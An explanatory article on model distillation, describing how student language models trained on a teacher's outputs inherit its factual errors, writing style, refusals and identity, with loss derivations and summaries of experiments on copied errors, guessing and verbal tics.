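# How Models Trained on Another Model's Outputs Inherit Its Errors, Style and Identity

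## How one model's outputs become another model's training data

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers once trained these models almost entirely on text from people, such as web pages, books and conversations, but a growing share of the training text now comes from other language models. The model that produces the training data is called the teacher, the model trained on it is called the student, and the process is called distillation, whether or not the teacher's owner agrees to it. Developers usually do this to pass on a skill, such as following instructions or solving mathematics problems, for far less than it cost to develop the first time. But the student also picks up traits that nobody meant to pass on, including the teacher's factual errors, habitual phrases, refusals and sometimes its name, so that one company's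 model identifies itself as another company's product.

### The stages of training

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that the token that really came next in the training text gets a higher probability. The quantity that training pushes down is the loss. For the token $x_t$ at position $t$ it is

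$$-\log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

which is close to zero when the model gave that token a probability near 1, and about 4.6 (in natural logarithms) when the model gave it a probability of 0.01.

Developers first minimise this loss over huge collections of text, often trillions of tokens (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, *Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which can continue any text but has no settled habit of answering questions. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It normally begins with supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same loss to train the model to reproduce good answers to example prompts. Reinforcement learning often follows. The model writes its own answers, and a score from people, an automatic checker or another model determines which kinds of answer become more likely.

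*It's All Training* (2026) reports an experiment on two small models, one pretrained on English Wikipedia and the other on a collection of educational PDFs. Neither could produce a valid answer to a multiple-choice question. The researchers then fine-tuned both on about 100,000 conversations and 40,000 exam questions, which added roughly 0.2% to the training compute. Both could now answer questions on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but scored at the level of chance (24.0% and 25.6%). Fine-tuning had taught them the form of an answer but very little of the knowledge they needed. The contrast is less stark for larger base models, which already know much more.

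The company that runs an assistant usually begins each conversation with a system prompt, a set of instructions that often includes the model's name. The system prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so a model can give one name with it and a different name without it.

### Five routes from teacher to student

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, March 2023) made distillation from a commercial model look easy. The group started with 175 pairs of instructions and answers written by people. They gave these as examples to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, and had it write and answer more instructions, which produced 52,000 examples for under $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta, on those examples took three hours and cost less than another $100. In a blind comparison by the five student authors, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89 times. The group acknowledged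 that the test was small and covered only short, single-turn tasks, but the low price led others to imitate the method.

LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), a chatbot from researchers at several universities, was trained on users' conversations with ChatGPT instead of invented tasks. The team collected about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT. They computed the loss only on ChatGPT's replies, so Vicuna learned to produce those replies, with the users' messages as context. Users could type anything, so the conversations may include questions about the chatbot itself. LMSYS cautioned at release that Vicuna might not identify itself accurately.

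Training a model on another model's outputs was a novelty in 2023 but is now routine. For its Trinity Large model, the American company Arcee mixed public instruction data with prompts written by people and synthetic instructions from "stronger teacher models", according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). It then filtered the custom material for quality, formatting and length.

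The least contentious route is for a company to train models on outputs from its own models. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, built its reasoning model R1 on a base model with 671 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company then trained other models on reasoning traces from this project, meaning the working a model writes before its final answer. One of these models has only 8 billion parameters. *Evaluating the effectiveness of open-weight LLMs for multi-domain Bengali text classification*, which tested it, describes it as built on Llama 3.1, which Meta pretrained, and as inheriting its reasoning from R1.

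Companies also distil their rivals' models. They seldom admit it, and the public mostly hears accusations, but at least one executive has admitted it under questioning. On 30 April 2026, Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI's Sam Altman that his company xAI had to some extent distilled OpenAI's models, as Semafor reported in *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026). Bernama published a report of the same testimony from the German news agency dpa as *Musk Says OpenAI 'partially' Used To Train X-AI Models* (2026). Neither report says how much text xAI used or what its models learned from it.

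A developer can also train on a teacher model's text without querying the teacher, by downloading a public dataset. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a language model built primarily for Tamil, describes one such case. The project allowed commercial models such as Claude and GPT to plan the work and write the user's side of training conversations, but not the replies that the student would learn. An audit found that text from commercial models had got in anyway. Late in pretraining, the model had seen two public Tamil datasets that others had produced with commercial models. One was a translation of Alpaca, whose answers an OpenAI model wrote in 2023. The translation's page lists a licence that allows commercial use, but the licence on the original Stanford data forbids it.

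Sometimes the teacher only edits or grades. The same audit of Agaram found 122 prepared questions and answers about the model's identity. Claude had rewritten 37 of the lines, including some of the answers, but the released model did not train on them. For grading, van Duijn and colleagues cite Zephyr, a small model whose developers used strong models both to write candidate answers and to rank them. A grader influences the student even when it writes nothing, because its preferences determine which answers the student moves towards. Rewriting is now used for pretraining too. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes synthetic instructions at pretraining scale and cautions that training on them may amplify the generating model's biases and errors.

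Finally, in web contamination, developers train on another model's outputs without choosing to, because the web text they collect contains them. DeepSeek says that it pretrained R1's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books. It says that some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, which it did not include on purpose, and that its own model may have learned from them indirectly. Outsiders cannot inspect the data to check this account, but such contamination is hard to avoid for anyone who collects web text written after chatbots became popular.

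### Text or probabilities

What a student model can copy depends on how much its training data reveals about the teacher. In sequence distillation, the student trains only on text sampled from the teacher. In logit distillation, it learns to match the probability the teacher gives every possible next token at each position. (Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.) *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) traces sequence distillation to a 2016 paper by Kim and Rush, and logit distillation to a 2015 paper by Hinton and colleagues.

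Suppose a teacher has written "The capital of Australia is" and gives the next token a probability of 0.8 for "Canberra" and 0.2 for "Sydney". In logit distillation, the student receives both probabilities, while in sequence distillation it receives only one word and would need many samples of the same sentence to estimate them.

Logit distillation requires the teacher's logits, which are often unavailable. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) points out that many commercial models do not expose their logits to outside users, and text from a public dataset or web page comes without probabilities. Most distillation between companies is therefore sequence distillation. Van Duijn and colleagues show that when only the text is available, the objective of logit distillation reduces to ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. The student's target is still the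 teacher's distribution, but the student has to estimate it from samples. Sampling would be necessary for whole answers anyway, because the number of possible sequences makes an exact comparison intractable, as *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) notes. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible answers of 100 tokens.

### Why imitation is indiscriminate

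The loss itself explains why a student takes on faults along with skills. Fix a prompt, and let $q(y)$ be the probability that the teacher gives answer $y$ and $p(y)$ the probability that the student gives it. The loss on a whole answer is the sum of the losses on its tokens, which equals $-\log p(y)$. Averaged over answers that the teacher samples, the loss is

$$-\sum_y q(y)\log p(y) \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_y q(y)\log q(y)}_{H(q)} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}}_{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}.$$

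The step from left to right only adds and subtracts $\sum_y q(y)\log q(y)$. The term $H(q)$ is the teacher's entropy, which measures how varied its answers are and does not depend on the student. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from teacher to student, which is never negative and is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are identical. So the loss is lowest when the student gives every answer exactly as often as the teacher does, whether or not the answer is true.

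An imaginary teacher answers the question "What is the capital of Australia?" in three ways. It replies "Canberra." 50% of the time, "Great question! It's Canberra." 30% of the time, and "Sydney.", which is false, 20% of the time. The table compares three students.

| Student | "Canberra." | "Great question! It's Canberra." | "Sydney." | Average loss | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the teacher exactly | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.030 | 0 |
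| Almost never gives the false answer | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 1.458 | 0.429 |
| Almost never opens with the compliment | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 1.821 | 0.792 |

The more truthful student has a higher loss than the exact copy, and training would push it back towards answering "Sydney" one time in five. Dropping the compliment raises the loss even more, because the teacher uses the compliment more often than it makes the mistake. A student that gave "Sydney" zero probability would have an infinite loss.

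Real training differs from this picture in a few ways. A dataset often holds only one answer per prompt, as Alpaca does. If that answer were "Sydney", a student that always says "Sydney" would have the lowest loss on that example, so the student could learn to repeat an occasional teacher error consistently unless other examples counteracted it. Students also add their own errors. A small student may lack the capacity to match its teacher, and in use it has to continue its own text, mistakes included, after training only on the teacher's. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* lists both problems as weaknesses of current practice.

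Developers can also change the target. If they delete every "Sydney" before training, the probabilities become 0.625, 0.375 and 0, and the same loss now trains the student to give the correct answer. But someone has to recognise the error first, because filters for formatting and length, like Arcee's, would not remove a false answer that is neatly written.

### What a student can inherit

A perfect copy of the teacher's distribution would contain all of it, but actual students copy only parts. It helps to distinguish what a student can inherit: the teacher's errors, its writing style (vocabulary, sentence patterns, layout), the name it gives for itself or its maker, the requests it refuses, and its hidden traits. A hidden trait, such as a preference, can pass to the student through data with no visible connection to it, an effect that researchers call subliminal learning.

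A model can inherit some of its teacher's traits without others, partly because the traits appear in different parts of the training data. Style is present in every answer, so almost any sample of the teacher's text will carry it. A particular false belief may appear in one example out of thousands. The teacher's name appears mainly when somebody asks for it, and a dataset of only mathematics problems may contain no such question, nor any request the teacher would refuse. A developer can also correct one trait and leave the others alone. A few dozen rewritten answers about identity, or a line in the system prompt, may change the name a model gives without changing how it writes paragraphs.

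A student model can also copy its teacher's style without matching its factual accuracy. Alpaca's answers were short, like those of its teacher, text-davinci-003, but Taori and colleagues found that it made things up more often. For example, it said the capital of Tanzania was Dar es Salaam, though the capital has been Dodoma since 1974. Van Duijn and colleagues describe this gap as a general risk of imitation and say that often only targeted tests reveal it. Similar style is therefore poor evidence that a student has learned its teacher's knowledge or its factual errors.

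## How a teacher's factual errors pass to its student

A student can make false statements because of its teacher in at least three ways. In the simplest, the student learns to repeat a false statement that the teacher made. A student can also learn to guess. Suppose the teacher correctly gives 1847 as the date of an obscure village church, and nothing in the student's pretraining mentioned that church. Training the student to write "1847" may teach it to give a precise date for any church it is asked about, whether or not it knows the date. Finally, a student that trains on reasoning traces can copy a faulty step, such as rechecking a correct answer until it changes to a wrong one.

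A student can answer wrongly because it memorised the teacher's error, guessed, or copied a faulty reasoning step. A memorised error matches the teacher's. A wrong guess may not match anything the teacher wrote. Training can lead the student to guess even if all the teacher's statements are true, so correcting the teacher's facts would not prevent these errors. A copied faulty step can lead the student to a wrong answer even when the teacher's own reasoning trace ended in a correct one.

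### Scattered and systematic errors

Whether a student repeats an error depends heavily on how consistently its teacher makes it. Suppose two teachers are asked the same question many times. Teacher A gives the right answer 70% of the time and spreads the other 30% evenly over 30 different wrong answers. Teacher B gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A student that matches its teacher's probabilities exactly will have the same error rate as its teacher if it samples its answers at random. But developers often set a model to give its most likely answer, in which case teacher A's student is always right and teacher B's is always wrong.

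Real datasets contain only a few answers to each question, so luck matters too. The table shows the probability that the right answer is the most frequent one in the student's training data, counting ties as failures.

| Sampled answers per question | Teacher A (scattered errors) | Teacher B (systematic error) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 5 | 96% | 32% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 15% |

Training a student on more samples from its teacher averages out the teacher's random errors but reinforces its systematic ones. Keeping only the teacher's most frequent answer has the same effect, so catching a systematic error requires a filter that checks answers against an outside source. Adding a second teacher may not help, since models from different companies share some of their errors.

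The calculation treats each question separately, but real students do not learn that way. What a student learned in pretraining may outweigh a single wrong answer from the teacher, and a mistake the teacher repeats across many answers may spread to the student's answers on questions the teacher was never given.

### Copied errors in particle physics

The cleanest measurement of copied errors comes from small classifiers in particle physics. Proton collisions at the Large Hadron Collider produce sprays of particles called jets. A jet tagger estimates the probability that a jet came from a particular kind of particle, here a top quark. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) distilled each of six teachers into each of five small students, for 30 pairs. They also trained each student without a teacher for comparison. They set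 every tagger's threshold so it accepted half of the real top-quark jets, then counted the background jets it accepted by mistake.

In all 30 pairs, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the same student did when trained without a teacher. The table gives the counts for one student, a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models), with the weakest and the strongest of the six teachers.

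| Teacher | Mistakes shared with the teacher: without, then with distillation | Mistakes the teacher does not make: without, then with distillation |
|---|---|---|
| ParT (weakest) | 329, then 372 | 185, then 87 |
| ParT, pretrained and fine-tuned (strongest) | 211, then 235 | 303, then 100 |

Distillation from the strongest teacher made the student a much better tagger, removing 203 of its own mistakes, but it also introduced 24 of the teacher's.

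This is a clean test because each jet has a known true class and the tagger can give only two answers, so shared mistakes can be counted without judging whether two differently worded sentences contain the same false claim. The students without a teacher matter just as much, because some jets are hard for any tagger. The small transformer shared 329 mistakes with ParT without ever learning from it. Agarwal and colleagues also looked at background jets on which two teachers disagreed. A student was more likely to accept such a jet if its own teacher had accepted it, so the extra mistakes came from that teacher.

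The result may not carry over directly to language models. The taggers learned from their teachers' probabilities and from the true class of every jet, which had 30% of the weight in the loss. A language model trained on another model's text usually has no separate set of true answers to correct it, so it could inherit more of its teacher's errors. The taggers also chose between only two classes, so whenever a teacher and its student both misclassified a jet, they gave the same wrong answer.

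Few studies have measured this directly in language models. For a comparable test, researchers would have to collect the teacher's false claims and check whether the student repeats each one. They would also need a copy of the same base model trained on other data, because the base model may have already learned the same false claims from the web. An experiment that only counts the student's false statements can't distinguish copied errors from guesses.

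### Learning to guess

In 2023 John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that supervised fine-tuning could teach a model to make things up. According to the summary of his argument in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), every training example rewards the model for answering, whether or not it knows the answer, so it learns to answer either way. If that is right, distillation from a stronger teacher is risky even when the teacher is accurate, because the teacher will state many facts that the student never learned.

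Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known early test in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using Google's PaLM 2-S base model and short factual questions, such as where a town is located. To find out which questions the model could already answer, they asked each one with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, taking the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples each time. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these answers was right. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. All the answers in the training data were correct.

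The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the best point, after five to ten passes through the data, the unknown facts had done almost no harm. After 50 passes the model had memorised everything, and the harm was large. A model that trained only on unknown facts answered 95.6% of the best-known test questions correctly at the early stopping point and 55.8% at the end. With only well-known facts in training, the figure barely moved, from 98.7% to 98.4%. Across all the datasets and stages of training, a simple formula fitted the overall test accuracy well:

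$$\text{accuracy (\%)} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u,$$

where $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to reproduce, and $u$ is the same share for unknown facts. A fully memorised dataset gives about 44% if all its facts were known beforehand and about 29% if none were.

This experiment supported Schulman's warning about new facts, but it did not separate his explanation from another possible one. Gekhman and colleagues found that the model gave fewer correct answers, even to questions it had reliably answered correctly before. The model could have learned to guess, or the new facts could have damaged its knowledge of the old ones.

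Kaplan and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. They first reproduced the effect in newer Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. When half the training facts were unknown, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 percentage points. Without the unknown facts, it stayed steady. Next they taught a model the countries of invented places. Some had names that resembled real ones, like "Bergadena", which combines Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random labels like "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million invented places, accuracy on real places fell by 39 percentage points when the names were realistic and by at most 4 when they were random. A general habit of answering would not explain this difference, since the model lacked the answer in both cases. With 10,000 places and names of intermediate realism, the loss grew as the names became more realistic,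 from 2.1 points to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3.

They explain the pattern with a simplified model of memory. Each place has an internal representation, a list of numbers $k$, and each country has a direction $u$ in the model's output. A training step on a new place with answer $a$ changes the score of country $y$ for an old place by roughly

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a-\bar{u}\rangle\,\langle k_{\text{new}},\,k_{\text{old}}\rangle,$$

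where $\eta$ is the size of the training step, $\bar u$ is the average output direction under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets are dot products, which are large when two lists of numbers point the same way. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes Milan towards Greece as well, because the two names have similar representations. A random label pushes just as hard, but the last factor is close to zero.

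The same forgetting occurs with real distillation data. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 15,000 of the Alpaca examples, its accuracy on a set of held-out facts fell from 82.0% before fine-tuning to 79.5% by the end. So training on a teacher's answers can make a student lose facts it already had, which is a different kind of damage from guessing.

None of this rules out learned guessing, because Kaplan and colleagues scored only questions that the model could answer beforehand, while Schulman's argument also covers questions it never could. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a more relevant finding from 2024 that a fine-tuned model, when asked a question it cannot answer, imitates the responses that accompanied unknown examples in its fine-tuning data. The model would therefore produce a confident date if those responses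 were confident dates, or admit ignorance if they did.

*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent test of this idea. They used Qwen 3 4B and a public set of conversations in which human volunteers had written the answers. With the help of an OpenAI model, they split every answer into claims and wrote five questions about each claim. The base model answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if the model gave a matching answer to at least two of the questions and a contradictory answer to no more than two. About 79% of the factual claims met this standard.

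They then built three versions of the training set. All had the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, but kept different shares of known and unknown claims. They asked each model for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia.

| Known claims in the training answers | People the model declined to describe | Supported claims in total | Share of claims supported |
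|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, so the jump from 13 to 214 did not come from more examples of refusing. When the training answers stayed within what the base model had already learned, the model was far more likely to respond that it could not write a biography, as Schulman's argument predicts. The effect also looks more like a threshold than a gradual one, since training on answers in which half the claims were unknown to the base model did about as much harm as training on answers in which all of them were. Because it refused more often, the cautious model made fewer true statements overall, and its percentage of true statements was better partly because it skipped the hardest people. The answers in the three sets also differed somewhat in length, which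 Becker and colleagues could not control.

### A stronger teacher or a more familiar one

Becker and colleagues tested whether a model does better when trained on its own answers, as it might if unfamiliar facts cause guessing. They used the simplest method, replacing the volunteers' answers to factual questions with the base model's own. This did not help, and the share of supported claims in the biographies was 34.0%, compared with 36.0% for the volunteers' answers. The base model's answers contain false statements, which training may reinforce.

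Self-training did better when a stronger model first corrected the answers. *Winning Big with Small Models* (Lewis, White and colleagues, 2025) compared training a model on its own answers with training it on a stronger model's, using questions about a Samsung television. The system received the relevant passage of the user manual with each question. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and GPT-4o, a much stronger OpenAI model, each wrote two questions with answers for each of the manual's 208 sections. GPT-4o then corrected both sets, and the researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama on each. On 100 test questions, human judges found made-up information in seven answers from the self-trained model and nine from the model trained on GPT-4o's set. On a larger set of questions, an automatic check found support in the manual for 88.8% of the self-trained model's claims and 89.6% of the other model's, a difference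 that was not statistically significant.

Lewis and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o's better answers had lost their advantage because they were less familiar to Llama. To test this, they measured the perplexity of every question and answer under the original Llama model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and it is lower for more predictable text. They then built two training sets, each half from Llama and half from GPT-4o. The first contained the pairs that were most predictable relative to the other model's pair for the same passage, and the second contained the least predictable. After training on the predictable set, 91.0% of the model's claims were supported, compared with 88.3% after training on the unpredictable set, a significant difference.

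That fits the idea that unfamiliar training text encourages false statements, though low perplexity can also reflect plain wording or easy questions. The manual supplied the facts, so the experiment tests faithful reading more than memorised knowledge. GPT-4o also influenced the self-trained model, because it had edited that model's data. Lewis and colleagues counted false statements without checking whether GPT-4o had made the same ones, so their comparison provides little evidence about copied errors.

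They attribute the effect of familiarity to exposure bias, the mismatch between training on text from another source and then having to continue text the model generated itself. The problem grows with the length of the answer. Suppose a student has a 0.1% chance at each token of straying from anything its teacher would write, and never recovers. It would complete 90% of 100-token answers without straying, but only 37% of 1,000-token answers. Real models sometimes recover, but reasoning traces are long enough for small errors to matter.

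### Faulty steps in reasoning traces

Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, studied what goes wrong when small models learn to reason from larger ones. They first examined a form of distillation in which the student writes its own solutions and the teacher's probabilities determine which of them become more likely. This only works well if the teacher gives higher probabilities to good solutions. They had a small Qwen model write 16 solutions to each problem and compared those that ended in right and wrong answers. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher, the loss favoured a wrong solution over a right one on 36% to 39% of mathematics problems and on 60% of a set of graduate-level questions. With a 32-billion-parameter teacher, the figure for the graduate-level questions rose to 66%. This kind of training can therefore make a student more likely to produce a faulty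 argument that it wrote itself.

In their main experiment, Zhan and colleagues made some teachers harder to learn from. They used reinforcement learning to reward a teacher both for correct answers and for writing text to which a much smaller model assigned low probability. The teacher's own accuracy hardly fell. On one set of mathematics problems, the altered version of Google's Gemma 3 12B scored 64.9%, slightly above the original's 63.9%. But its 4-billion-parameter student fell from 41.3% before distillation to 16.5% afterward. When the researchers instead rewarded the teacher for staying close to the smaller model, the student rose to 52.3%. A teacher's score on final answers is therefore a poor guide to whether training on its working will help or harm a student.

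In one of their examples, the problem asks how much a woman earns from selling her ducks' eggs, and the answer is $18. An altered Qwen teacher found this quickly, but went through several more rounds of checking and irrelevant alternatives before giving it as its final answer. Its student also reached $18, but then kept rechecking and restating it without ever finishing.

To classify the failures, the researchers took problems that the students had solved before distillation and failed after it. They read a sample of the answers, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to find similar cases, and refined their categories as they went. Three patterns recurred in both the Gemma and the Qwen students:

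- On questions of fact, students gave fluent but false answers with no sign of uncertainty. Zhan and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had rewarded the teachers for guessing and that distillation passed this overconfidence on.
- On reasoning problems, students reached a correct intermediate result, began an unnecessary check and switched to a wrong answer. When the researchers gave the teacher the same partial solution to continue, it kept the correct result 89% to 95% of the time.
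- Some students got stuck repeating a word or phrase, or drifted away from the required answer format.

They do not report what share of the failures came from overconfidence or from either of the other patterns.

The student's repetition is the most visible case of errors building up over a text. Zhan and colleagues trace part of it to the loss used in logit distillation. A teacher gives tiny probabilities to common words such as "the" even where they make no sense, and across a whole vocabulary these values can dominate the target the student is trained to match. The resulting errors are small at each token but compound, and once a student started repeating itself, it rarely recovered within the same answer.

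The researchers altered the teachers to cause these failures in their students, so the results show what faulty working can do to a student but not how often it happens in normal practice. The researchers scored final answers and did not trace individual wrong steps from teacher to student. For comparison, they ran ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same mathematics problems, which had much milder effects. The Gemma student improved from 41.3% to 48.5%, while the Qwen student fell from 52.6% to 46.0%.

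## How words, sentence patterns and formatting pass to a student

Because a teacher's style runs through nearly all of its answers, a student usually copies it sooner than any single fact.

### What makes up a model's style

Models' most familiar habits are their word choices. ChatGPT, for example, became known for using "delve", "intricate" and "underscore" in scientific writing. Models also have stock openings and closings. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o often began its answers with "certainly", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet often referred back to the prompt with phrases like "based on the text". Sentence templates are harder to search for because the words in them change. One common template rejects a modest description in favour of a grander one, as in "This isn't just a tool, it's a revolution." Models' punctuation and layout are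 also distinctive, especially their use of em dashes, bold text, headings and bulleted lists. In fiction, models keep reusing a few character names, such as Elara. In reasoning traces, they have other habits, such as breaking off with "Wait".

*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring pattern that has little to do with what the text needs at that point. Headings are a tic in a two-line reply, for example, though they help readers navigate a manual. Wu and colleagues looked for evidence on the models that eight developers offered on 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements. Most published figures describe older models and may not hold for newer ones.

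### Measuring overuse

The basic measure compares a word's frequency in model text with its frequency in similar text by people:

$$\text{overuse ratio}=\frac{\text{occurrences per million words of model text}}{\text{occurrences per million words of human text}}.$$

Suppose a word appears 12 times in 3 million words of abstracts written by people and 240 times in 2 million words of abstracts written by a model. The rates are 4 and 120 per million words, so the model uses the word 30 times as often as people do.

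The same calculation can compare two versions of a model. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.2 3B the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020 and had each write the rest. The base model used "underscore" 4.3 times per million words, and the post-trained version, Llama Instruct, used it 124.9 times, or 29 times as often. Llama Instruct used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and it used 813 of those significantly more than the human authors had in the real second halves.

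A high ratio can mislead when the base model rarely used the word. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 per million, a ratio of about 85, but 0.6 per million in a corpus of 2.3 million words is only one or two uses. "Radar" and "theanine", a compound found in tea, are also among the fastest risers, probably because of the topics of a few abstracts. The choice of baseline also matters. *Antislop* (2025) applies the method to phrases of two or three words in creative writing, and cautions that the overused patterns differ from one kind of writing to another.

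### Why students learn style quickly

If a teacher starts 30% of its answers with the same phrase, a dataset the size of Alpaca's, with 52,000 examples, would contain that phrase 15,600 times, on every kind of topic. A fact such as the capital of Tanzania might appear once. The phrase also fits almost any new answer, while the fact helps only with questions about Tanzania.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether cheap imitation could match ChatGPT, as Alpaca and Vicuna had led many people to think. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, mostly from ShareGPT. In a blind comparison on 255 new prompts, crowd workers rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

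The researchers also measured how closely the students' style matched ChatGPT's. The last column of the table compares two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt, which gives a rough upper limit on how closely a student could match ChatGPT's style.

| Match with ChatGPT's answer | LLaMA before imitation | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | A second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
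| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The students learned the confident tone first, and had fully acquired it by 20 million tokens, but their factual knowledge declined. On Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 before imitation to 15 afterward, while ChatGPT scored 31. In one example, a student answered a technical question with an introduction, a list of differences and a closing summary, just as ChatGPT had, but its answer was completely wrong. Crowd workers without expertise could easily miss such errors.

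Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers would gain more from better base models than from more imitation data. They found that broad imitation mostly changed how the answers sounded, but that imitation could improve performance on a narrow task. When they trained the same model on about 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, its score rose to 27.

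### How strongly the teacher determines the style

Sun and colleagues tested how distinctive each model's style is by training a classifier to identify which model wrote an answer. They gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and collected 11,000 answers from each. They trained the classifier on 10,000 answers per model, and it correctly identified 97.1% of the rest, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy was 96.3% for four smaller post-trained models and 87.3% for their base models. It fell to 59.8% for four sizes of the same model, Qwen 2.5, compared with 25% for guessing.

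To find out where the differences lay, Sun and colleagues altered the answers in various ways and trained a new classifier on each version. They used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to paraphrase, translate and summarise the answers.

| Version of the text | Accuracy on the five chat models |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% |
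| Letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Only the formatting kept | 73.1% |
| Paraphrased | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |

The classifier can identify most answers from word choice alone, since its accuracy stays high when the words are put in random order. But accuracy also stays above 90% after the answers are paraphrased or translated, so word choice cannot be the whole explanation. Sun and colleagues attribute this to meaning. Models differ in how much detail they give and which points they include, and a paraphrase keeps most of that. It may also keep the order of the points and the length of the answer, so the test does not completely separate meaning from structure. Length cannot explain everything, though, because the classifier still identified 93.0% of the answers when the researchers asked the four smaller models for one paragraph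 of at most 100 words.

The most important experiments for distillation changed either the base model or the teacher and kept the other the same. In one, the researchers fine-tuned base models from two companies, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on the same ChatGPT-written conversations. The two models came to write more alike, and the classifier's accuracy at telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In the other, they fine-tuned two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B on answers to the same prompts from Llama and Gemma, each copy on a different model's answers. The copies came to write so differently that a classifier could tell them apart 98.9% of the time.

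This is strong evidence that training data can outweigh the base model in determining style. The result does not show how closely each student matched its teacher, because the classifier compared the students with each other. Similar style also does not prove distillation. When Sun and colleagues trained a classifier without Grok's answers and then tested it on them, it labelled 82.8% as ChatGPT's, but models from different companies can write alike for several reasons.

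### Where the habits begin

A student can get "delve" from its teacher, but that doesn't explain why the teacher used it so often. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts for words that had become much more common between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason. They found 21 such words that ChatGPT also overused when writing abstracts.

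ChatGPT used these words far more often than they appeared in earlier biomedical abstracts, physics and mathematics preprints, news texts or Wikipedia pages. This counts against the explanation that the models had read them often in human text. Another popular explanation is that "delve" comes from the people who rate models' answers, many of whom speak varieties of English, such as Nigerian English, in which the word may be more common. Juzek and Ward found no sign of this in a collection of texts from different varieties. But the test was weak because the collection had only about a million words for most varieties, so a word with a frequency of 4 per million would appear about four times in each.

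*LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) argues that training to predict the next token itself favours conventional phrasing. That may explain why model prose is predictable, but it does not easily explain why models overuse certain words, because the training loss is lowest when a model uses each word as often as people do in the same context. Overuse could still arise when developers set a model to favour its most likely next token, since the model would then nearly always choose a word that is slightly more likely than its synonyms.

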